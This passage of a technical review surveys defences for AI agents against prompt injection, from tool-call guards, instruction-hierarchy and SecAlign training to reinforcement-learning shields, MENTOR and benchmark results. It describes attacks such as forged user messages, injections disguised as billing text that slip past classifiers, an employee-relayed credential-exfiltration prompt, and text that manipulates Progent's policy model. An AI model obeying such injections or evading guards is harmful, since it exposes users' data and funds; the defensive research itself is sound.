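- RTBAS tracks the flow of information with the help of a model and a statistical screener.

Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can reason formally about such a guard as a whole, so it can make a forbidden action rarer but cannot rule it out. Whether a guard is symbolic or neural depends on both the product and how a company sets it up. They count Progent as symbolic because of its policy language, but Progent can also take its policies from a language model, and they count another system, AgentGuardian, as neural for that reason.

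An attacker cannot steer a model that drafts a policy before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model can still make mistakes, but a person can inspect the draft. If the model instead takes part in every check, it may read the attacker's text each time.

Defenders of external enforcement can answer that these inputs form a short list, an engineer can examine each one, and repairs last. Anthropic now waits for the user's consent before reading project settings, and Cowork's guard accepts traffic to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session's own credentials. Peters-Gill and colleagues give agents a separate channel for untrusted values, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads them. This answer is stronger for mature components than for new ones, and most policies for agents are new. In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation software held up, while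 the parts the company had written itself failed.

### Can any policy tell a true claim from a false one?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more general objection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email need not contain anything that looks like an attack, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real. A guard that ignores all such claims will also block refunds that the head of department did approve.

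Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. The norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what conditions it may pass. Their argument extends the theory from disclosures to actions in general. An attacker can lie about any of the five factors, choosing a lie that would make the action proper if it were true. The attacker can also appeal to the user's interests without misstating any of the five, for example by warning that an important client is about to leave.

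The formal version compares two situations. In one the action is appropriate. In the other an attacker has produced exactly the same appearance, and the action is wrong. Let o be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including the results of any checks. Since o is the same in both situations, any policy must act with the same probability p in both. Then:

- the probability of carrying out the attack is p;
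- the probability of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − p.

The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A deterministic guard has p = 0 or p = 1, so it is certain to make one of the two errors.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they have not shown this for every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. If the guard can look up the approval in the company's own records, the two situations no longer look the same. They argue informally that the problem will persist, because attackers can invent any number of contexts while each method of verification covers only some of them.

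This last step is weaker than it looks, because a guard does not have to evaluate every story. It can accept a short list of grounds and ignore the rest. If the guard pays a refund only when the approval system contains an entry from the head of department, an attacker gains nothing by inventing a new reason and has to get a false entry into the system. The drawback is that the guard also refuses some legitimate requests, such as one that the head approved in the corridor but nobody has recorded yet. This design is consistent with the theorem, since a guard with p = 0 never carries out the attack. The theorem therefore establishes a trade-off between security and usefulness, and the word "always" in the title fits only agents that must act on claims they cannot check.

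Checks could also catch some of the paper's attacks. The most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the agent accepted as the user's permission. A search of the user's sent mail could expose many of these forgeries. Appeals to the user's interests are harder to check, because there may be no record of whether, for example, a client is really about to leave. The guard could ask the user, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure how often people approve an attack.

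The theorem doesn't favour training over rules either. It applies to every way of choosing an action, including a perfectly trained model, because no method can distinguish two situations that look identical. Training can help when the evidence is present but no rule can detect it, as when a request makes no sense given the rest of the correspondence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves suggest combining a model that reasons about context with a system layer that checks claims against reliable records.

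### Why open-ended agents need a robust model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues for training the model, using the example of a browser agent that views web pages, clicks and types as its user would. The agent may encounter hostile text in emails, shared documents, forums and any web page, and it can take many of the same actions as its user in a browser. Nobody can list in advance the clicks a user's tasks will require. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", and wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

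Hong and colleagues, who favour symbolic guards, concede much of this. An airline agent with a few reservation tools can have a complete set of rules, but a general-purpose assistant has too many possible tasks and tools for that. They conclude that companies should deploy narrow agents where a mistake would have serious consequences. Supporters of training the model want to keep the general assistant and improve its judgement.

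Better judgement could also catch some of the false content that even a sound guard lets through in permitted actions.

### How instruction hierarchy training works

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposed ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, the user's message second and the results of tools last. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

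They made separate training examples for the two cases. When the instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level ones.

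In this first version, Wallace and colleagues assumed the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. That works for an assistant that only summarises, but not when a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a more recent method from OpenAI. The order is now system, developer, user, tool. They define the ideal behaviour by starting with the set B₀ of all possible responses and going down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then:

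Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page asks for the PIN. The first two instructions allow only summaries that omit the PIN. None of these satisfies the page's request, so the model ignores it. Read literally, the formula also makes the model obey any additional request in the page that the higher-priority instructions don't rule out. The protection therefore depends on how much the model infers from the user's words about what the user does not want. The formula does not cover false statements, because they are not instructions.

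The training uses reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-priority rule, such as replying only in a certain data format, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. A second model acts as the attacker. It writes a conflicting message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then earns a reward if its response passes the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

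Guo and colleagues used programs as graders because a model trained on another model's verdicts may learn to get good verdicts without doing the task, which would be specification gaming during training. The training therefore leaves out conflicts that a program cannot grade, and the model has to apply what it learns from simple rules to matters of judgement. It did so to some extent, as average robustness for GPT-5-Mini, a small model, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, many of them unlike the training tasks.

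### How SecAlign works

SecAlign teaches the model a narrower lesson, never to take instructions from data. In the version described in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the developer puts outside text in a separate message type reserved for untrusted input. The researchers build training examples from ordinary requests. One example asks for a recipe and supplies the name of a dish as data, with an unrelated question about yoga inserted next to it. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected one answers the yoga question.

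The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Let x be the input with the inserted question, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. For each example, training minimises:

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale of the comparison. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more than the original model did. Comparing it with the original discourages large changes in behaviour.

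The first version of SecAlign put the inserted instruction at the end of the data in every example. Some models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's own request, and returned nothing. Chen and colleagues now put about half the insertions at the beginning, and take both answers from the original model so that training does not change its style. The revised models kept most of their usefulness and resisted many more attacks.

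Critics object that rule layers depend on text being correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted, among other things, and these methods still depend on that too. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent's software correctly identifies trustworthy text and puts it in the right kind of message. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that errors here are serious because training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, including an attacker's text that the software has mislabelled. A well-trained model may therefore obey mislabelled text more readily than an untrained one.

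### What laboratories say about combining the two

Laboratories now train their models against attacks generated by other models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from an attacker model called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that agents process. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

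Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

Both companies combine training with external limits. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares attacks on agents to the manipulation of customer-service staff. An employer trains its staff but expects customers to mislead them sometimes, so its software also caps the refunds staff can give. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. For the rest, a separate mechanism checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party and, if so, either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

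Anthropic's engineers advise developers to contain the agent's environment before steering the model, because training affects what a model tends to do but doesn't limit what it can do. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on about 0.1% of single attempts, but on 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, training the model to give the user priority offered little protection. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer in every run.

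Such a block also answers part of the argument from open-ended work. A developer can let an agent run any program inside a sealed environment and restrict only which files and addresses it can reach, without listing the permitted actions in advance. But these limits do not establish whether a permitted action is right. A cap on refunds limits how much a dishonest customer can take, but for claims below the cap, the company still depends on the agent's judgement, or on a delivery record that the guard can check, to determine whether the parcel really arrived late.

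## What shielding in reinforcement learning guarantees

Most guards on tool calls check one proposed call at a time. In reinforcement learning, engineers can go further by computing a shield from a formal specification and a model of the environment. They can then prove that the shielded system never breaks the specification, whatever actions the learner chooses. The proof depends on conditions that are easier to meet for a water tank controller than for an assistant that reads email.

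### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) uses the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have to coordinate with other lights, sensors and pedestrian buttons, which can make it too complex to verify, but only a few rules are critical. The two roads must never have green lights at the same time, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The method generates a shield, a small component that reads the controller's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when it would break a rule.

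Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the controller and shield together always satisfy the rules. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a traffic-light shield that kept both lights red forever would qualify. The shield is built from the rules, not the controller's design, so it works with any controller. It must also correct each output immediately, since a traffic light cannot pause. This is easier for a guard on tool calls, which can hold a call for as long as necessary or stop the agent.

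Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program may do damage while it learns. Their specifications use temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic: G means "always", F "eventually" and X "at the next step". One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and has an inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, part of the specification reads:

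`G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))`

These are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment in a run. The original shields enforce only safety properties, not requirements that something good eventually happens, because a run that has not yet met such a requirement might still do so.

The model of the environment can be rough. In the tank example, it includes only that an open valve lets in one to two litres a second and that users draw off up to one litre a second. The learner's task is to save energy, but the shield needs no information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. From the rules and the model, the software works out a limit that no rule states: the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve has to stay open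 for three seconds, which could add six litres.

### Working out the safe states by hand

The software finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any result the model allows. The agent wins if it never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to a different flight, and the one rule is that the traveller must never be stranded without a ticket on the day of travel. This invented game has five states:

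| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Old ticket | Book new flight | New ticket, or Old ticket if the flight is full |
| Old ticket | Cancel old flight | Cancelling |
| Cancelling | Wait | No ticket |
| No ticket | Book new flight | New ticket, or Stranded if the flight is full |
| No ticket | Wait | Stranded |
| New ticket | Cancel old flight, or finish | New ticket |
| Stranded | None | The rule is broken |

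Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard calculation, which works backwards from the unsafe states. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each round adds every state in which the environment can force the agent into the current set, whichever action the agent takes:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : every action available in s has a possible result in Dᵢ}

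The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever. In the example:

- D₀ = {Stranded}.
- D₁ adds No ticket, because waiting leads to Stranded and booking may do so too.
- D₂ adds Cancelling, because its only action leads to No ticket.
- D₃ adds nothing. In Old ticket, the agent can book a new flight, and both possible results lie outside D₂.

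The winning region is therefore W = {Old ticket, New ticket}. The shield permits an action only if all of its possible results are in W. When the traveller has only the old ticket, the agent may book but may not cancel. Once the traveller has the new ticket, the agent may cancel the old one.

Cancelling first breaks no rule immediately, because the harm comes later. A guard that checked only whether the next call would strand the traveller would allow the cancellation, leaving no safe call to make next. The shield does not ensure that the traveller gets the new flight, however. If every flight is full, the agent keeps the old ticket indefinitely, which satisfies the specification.

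The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game. The water tank's game has 602 states. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the learner chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the ticket example, when the traveller has the old ticket, a pre-shield would offer the agent only "book". If the agent chose "cancel", a post-shield would replace it with "book".

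A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has already been trained, but it can mislead the learner during training. If the learner proposes an unsafe action and the replacement earns a reward, the learner may credit the reward to its own proposal and keep making it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that punishing the unsafe proposal does not guarantee that it disappears from the learned policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. The learner can also rank several actions so that the shield can take the first safe one.

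Many guards on tool calls do less than a post-shield, because they only refuse the call and return an error, leaving the agent to find an alternative.

### Shields that allow some risk

The shields described so far do not account for how likely each outcome is. The shield in the ticket example would forbid cancelling first even if flights were full only 2% of the time. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an absolute guarantee is sometimes impossible. For example, a delivery drone cannot be guaranteed to avoid colliding with an aircraft that flies erratically. Probabilistic shields therefore keep the chance of a violation below a stated limit.

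A shield that checks each action against the limit separately can let the total risk exceed that limit. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, the limit is a 10% chance of disaster over four steps. At every step the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, so it may take the risky action only once. A shield that considered only the risk from the current step onwards, and assumed safe behaviour afterwards, would approve the risky action every time. Taking it four times brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

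*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a widely used type of probabilistic shield, which blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor, does not guarantee any limit on the overall risk. The paper also proves that no shield can both always enforce a risk limit between 0 and 1 and never interfere with an agent that already respects it.

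The proof needs only five states. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to the left or the right room. In each room the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one, and the limit is a 50% chance of death. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 50%, which the limit allows. An agent that would take it in both rooms is certain to die. The shield receives no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, the second agent exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would take it only in that room and so was within the limit.

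Heck and colleagues therefore keep the limit and give up some of the agent's freedom. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded choices one by one and permits each if even the worst behaviour this would allow stays within the limit. In simulations of a delivery drone that pursued its reward without regard for safety, the risk without a shield was 24%, and the limit was 20%. An absolute shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the drone's chosen actions. A variant of the older probabilistic shield allowed all of them and left the risk at 24%. The new shield allowed 66% and kept the risk at 20%. In a second drone simulation, the older shield happened to stay within the limit and allowed more actions than the new one (92% against 74%), but with the new method the designer knows beforehand that the limit will hold.

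### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof for absolute shields supports the following statement. The system never enters an unsafe state, however badly the learner behaves, if:

- it starts in the winning region;
- the model includes everything the real environment can do;
- the shield reads the current state correctly;
- no action reaches the environment except through the shield.

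The model may include events that never happen, which only makes the shield stricter, but it must not leave out an event that can happen. In the ticket example, the model assumes that the airline never cancels a ticket on its own. If the airline can do so, Old ticket is no longer safe, and no absolute shield exists for a traveller who starts there. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

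Probabilistic shields need even more knowledge, because they depend on how likely events are as well as which events are possible. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) presents a method with a strict guarantee during both training and testing, provided that the dynamics relevant to safety are known. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how the guarantee weakens as knowledge decreases. With an exact model, its shield limits the risk from the start of training. With a model estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without a model, the shield relies on a learned estimate of the risk, and the theory establishes only that this estimate eventually becomes accurate. To stop small risks from adding up, the method divides the total allowed risk among the steps.

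The shield also needs correct labels. It works with a label such as "level above 99 litres" rather than with the real tank, and someone has to supply the function that produces the label. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library in which the user writes this function, unless the environment is one of their own grid worlds. They name modelling effort as one of the main reasons few researchers use shields. The library can currently handle only small models. In one of its demonstrations, an unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training, while shielded learners slipped only a few times.

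The basic proofs assume that the shield always has the exact current state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, proves its result on minimal correct post-shields for games with perfect information. When information is incomplete, the shield can keep its guarantee by allowing only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observation. If a booking website shows only "processing", the traveller may or may not have a new ticket, so the shield has to forbid cancelling the old one until the website confirms the booking. This approach still requires a list of what can happen. Goodall and Belardinelli cite earlier work in which safety holds under partial observation if the designer knows which states can follow which.

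Delay has a similar effect. While the tank's valve is open, the level can rise by two litres a second, so a reading that is two seconds old may be four litres too low. A shield that treats the reading as current could let the tank overflow. If the delay is never more than two seconds, the designer can make the shield close the valve when the reading is four litres below the usual cutoff. A known maximum sensor error can be handled in the same way. But if the error has no known limit, or if someone falsifies the reading, the shield may enforce its rules for a state the system is not in, and the proof no longer applies.

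### Where guards on language models differ

Shielding assumes that the learner can't be trusted. The proof covers every learned policy, so it would also cover one that an attacker controls completely. It also treats the environment as an opponent, and a stranger's email can be one of the opponent's moves. Advocates of external enforcement make the same assumptions about prompt injection. However, the proof limits the attacker to moves in the model and assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the labels. Probabilistic shields are a poor fit for attacks because an attacker can deliberately cause an event that the model treats as unlikely. For example, the model may give a flight a 2% chance of being full, but an attacker can buy the last seat.

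Most guards do not use a model of the environment to predict what happens after a call. Progent compares a call with its rules, and FORGE checks the record of earlier events. Their guarantees are narrower than a shield's but rest on fewer assumptions. For example, a rule that email may go only to three people can be enforced without a model of what the recipients might do. Shielding an open-ended assistant would require a model of websites, colleagues and software that nobody could write out in full.

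Checking each call on its own works as well as looking ahead when the call itself is the harm and refusing it is always harmless, as with sending a secret to an outsider. In game terms, every state is then safe because the agent can always decline. Looking ahead matters when an allowed call can leave the agent without a good option, as in the ticket example, or when the agent has a duty to act.

A robot's position usually comes from a sensor, and a known formula turns it into a label. An agent's tools often return prose, so a person or program has to decide whether an email grants approval or whether a customer's reason is urgent. If a language model does the labelling, its error has no known limit, so a designer can't allow for it as they could for error in a water tank.

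The game needs a finite list of actions, but the arguments of a tool call can contain any text or number. A guard can keep the list short by grouping calls by tool and by conditions on their arguments. Grouping does not help when a call runs a script, because the script's own actions may never pass through the shield.

### MENTOR: a shield built from a manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for agents that follow procedures in written manuals. In its main example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

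MENTOR turns the rules about order and duties into temporal logic. In simplified form, three of them read:

- `¬(train ∨ flight) W checked`: no booking until the agent has checked the distance. W means "weak until", so the ban lasts forever if the check never happens.
- `G(short → G ¬flight)`: after a result below 500 km, no flight.
- `F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed)`: the agent must eventually obtain a confirmed booking.

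The system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The last formula expresses a duty, which the original shields could not enforce. MENTOR enforces it by blocking the agent from finishing until the duty is done. In the main experiments, this block ended after 25 calls, so an agent could still finish without doing its duty.

Temporal logic of this kind cannot express conditions on arbitrary text or numbers. MENTOR therefore uses an SMT solver, like the one Progent uses to compare policies, to handle conditions on arguments, such as `class = business → business_allowed`. The solver can check a proposed value or find a permitted one.

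Language models translate each manual into these rules once. One model writes the rules, and a second writes example runs and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program finds where the rules and the marks disagree, and a third model settles the disagreements that remain after revision. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a successful translation does not prove that the rules capture every requirement correctly.

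The software then turns the temporal rules into a finite game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines their results. As in the ticket example, it marks calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that make progress towards fulfilling an outstanding duty.

While the agent works, a language model called the labeller supplies the facts. Before the first call, it turns the user's request into a structured record of details such as the route, the class and whether the user gave an urgent reason. When a tool returns prose, the labeller chooses one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list, or chooses none. Ordinary code makes every decision after that.

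Suppose the user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, returns the rule about distance and suggests the call that looks the distance up. The distance is 700 km, so flying is allowed. If the agent then tries to book business class, MENTOR blocks that call too and suggests the same booking in economy. This version, the prompt shield, returns its advice as text, so it helps only if the agent follows the advice.

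The token shield acts while the model is writing the call, and needs access to the model's probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. Let p(t) be the original probability of token t. The shield replaces it with:

- 0 if t would lead only to unsafe tools or would complete an unsafe value;
- p(t) + ηb if t continues a call that makes progress;
- p(t) otherwise.

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. η is a fixed strength, set to 0.5 in the experiments, and b starts at 1 and grows with each step on which the agent fails to make the suggested call. The shield restricts each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of arguments can still get past it. The ordinary check therefore runs again on the finished call.

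### How well MENTOR worked

In their main comparison, Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR against three other guards on MANTRA, a benchmark of 191 tasks in four domains. AgentSpec normally enforces hand-written rules, but in this test its rules came from MENTOR's translation process. Progent used a language model to write and update its policies, and DynaGuard is a learned judge. The table gives the average share of runs in which Qwen3, an open model with eight billion parameters, completed the task while following the manual. The standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points.

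| Domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt shield | MENTOR, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

Much of the difference seems to come from the advice. In 20 runs of a task like the Chicago booking, AgentSpec blocked business class 13 times, but in five runs the agent then booked no flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it misread a rule about asking the user for confirmation. Progent's rules checked only that the class was one of the three that exist, so they missed a forbidden business-class booking and an urgent reason the agent had invented. Progent is designed to limit privileges, not to enforce procedures,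 so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it stops attacks.

The comparison with AgentSpec could have been unfair because a competitor's software generated AgentSpec's rules. To check this, Anand and colleagues also tested AgentSpec with rules generated by its own method and got similar results.

MENTOR helped weaker agents most. In a second benchmark, AgentOrca, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each banking task five times. Without a shield, it completed no task correctly all five times. With the prompt shield, it did so on 76% of the tasks. On the airline tasks in MANTRA, the shielded Qwen3 model scored 75%, while an unshielded GPT-5.4 mini scored 47% and an unshielded Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 67%. Both unshielded models are small commercial models, so the result does not show that a shield can let a small model match the best available one.

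Stronger agents gained less. For Qwen3.6, a larger open model, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in the operations and retail domains. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 67% on airline tasks with or without the prompt shield. The shield sometimes made an agent more consistent but less likely to ever complete a hard task. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, GPT-5.4 mini's average success rate rose from 71% to 77%, but the share of tasks it completed at least once in five runs fell from 95% to 86%.

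The agent did not always follow the prompt shield's suggestions. In one task, it had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. The Llama model ignored the suggestion, repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. With the token shield, the model could not write the forbidden call. It checked the inventory and finished the task.

Replacing the labeller had a much larger effect. Qwen3 succeeded in all three of its runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, 70% with GPT-4.1 mini, and between 2% and 7% with five open models not specially trained for labelling. With a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the figure was 68%. Without any shield, Qwen3 succeeded in all five of its runs on at least a third of the tasks, so correct rules with a poor labeller were far worse than no rules. But in the retail domain, the choice of labeller made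 little difference.

The main experiments also relied on a strong model, Claude Opus 5, to translate the manual into a specification, and compliance dropped when weaker models did this. The translation is a one-time expense, and labelling with GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring program does not read the arguments of tool calls. Agents were supposed to look up a patient's details and enter them when registering the patient. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the program counted as successes, the agent had entered details that did not match what it had looked up. With the prompt shield, none of the runs counted as successes had this fault, because one of the rules compares the entered details with those looked up.

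MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it cannot correct what an agent tells a user, and Anand and colleagues say it does not suit tasks that require conversation with people. Their experiments do not include an attacker. The short list of labels limits what a hostile document can pass through the labeller, but a document that causes the labeller to choose the wrong label could still change which calls the shield allows.

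## Whether guards on tool calls hold under attack

Tests of guards under attack give conflicting results. In most of them, a guard written in ordinary code cuts the attack success rate to a few per cent, even when the model obeys the attacker. But on one large benchmark, two such guards had no measurable benefit. The results seem to differ mainly because the tests define a successful attack differently and give the agent different kinds of tools.

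### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a Slack workspace or a travel service. The agent receives ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and its tool calls change the simulated accounts and messages. The tester plants an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. Following the instruction would mean doing something the user never wanted, such as paying a stranger.

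The benchmark has 97 tasks and pairs each one with every attacker goal in the same setting. The banking setting, for example, has 16 tasks and nine attacker goals, which make 144 cases. A widely used version of the benchmark has 629 cases. After each run, separate checks record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. If a guard blocks the attacker's call, the attack counts as failed even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

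Narisetty and colleagues collect the headline results. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL aims to stop succeeded, but those kinds exclude injections that only distort text, such as a summary. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, Agent Security Bench. Their comparison gives no headline figure for FIDES.

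### Why a fixed set of attacks can flatter a defence

Defences tested on AgentDojo normally face the same handwritten attack texts. A classifier can score well by recognising the style of these texts, but a real attacker would write something else. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success on fixed attacks. In that study, adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

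A low attack success rate can also come from the model's own resistance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would look effective in that test.

AutoDojo replaces the fixed texts with ones that improve through feedback. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier attempts and how often each succeeded, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. It does this six times for each attacker goal. It has no information about the defence in place except these results. Ma and colleagues used this method against ten defences in three of AgentDojo's settings. The table gives attack success rates for some of these defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

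| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Code and a language model hold the agent to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard appeared to block the fixed attack completely. But in one run where the user asked the agent to pay a bill, AutoDojo's injected text resembled ordinary billing information. No sentence in it read as an instruction, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

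AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases, no better than the fixed attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues explain that CaMeL and a similar system, ROPE, check where a value came from, which rewording an injection does not change. This protection depends on the policies being correct.

AutoDojo also got past PIGuard more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as with a to-do list on a web page, than when the request specified everything (54.2% of cases versus 17.3%). Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, it succeeded in at most 11% of cases for both kinds of request. However, only four of the 57 tasks left the action open, and on many such tasks Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. This stops an attacker from changing anything, but it may also stop the agent from carrying out the to-do list.

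On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attacks again rarely succeeded against agents guarded by Progent. But even when not under attack, these agents completed fewer than 7% of their tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the same two models without Progent. An agent that can do so little gives an attacker little to exploit, so the low attack success rate is weak evidence that the guard works.

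The AutoDojo figures for Progent and DRIFT are also lower bounds. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions that used a cheaper language model for the learned parts, then tested them against versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who developed attacks directly against the GPT-4o versions might do better.

### An attack aimed at Progent's policy model

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the language model that updates Progent's policy while the agent works. Their planted text instructed the agent to take a malicious action and presented that action as a harmless part of the job, to get the policy model to add permission for it. They used Progent's default configuration, in which updates can add permissions as well as remove them.

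Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was the agent and also wrote the policies. The test used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, with every attacker goal, and ran three times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
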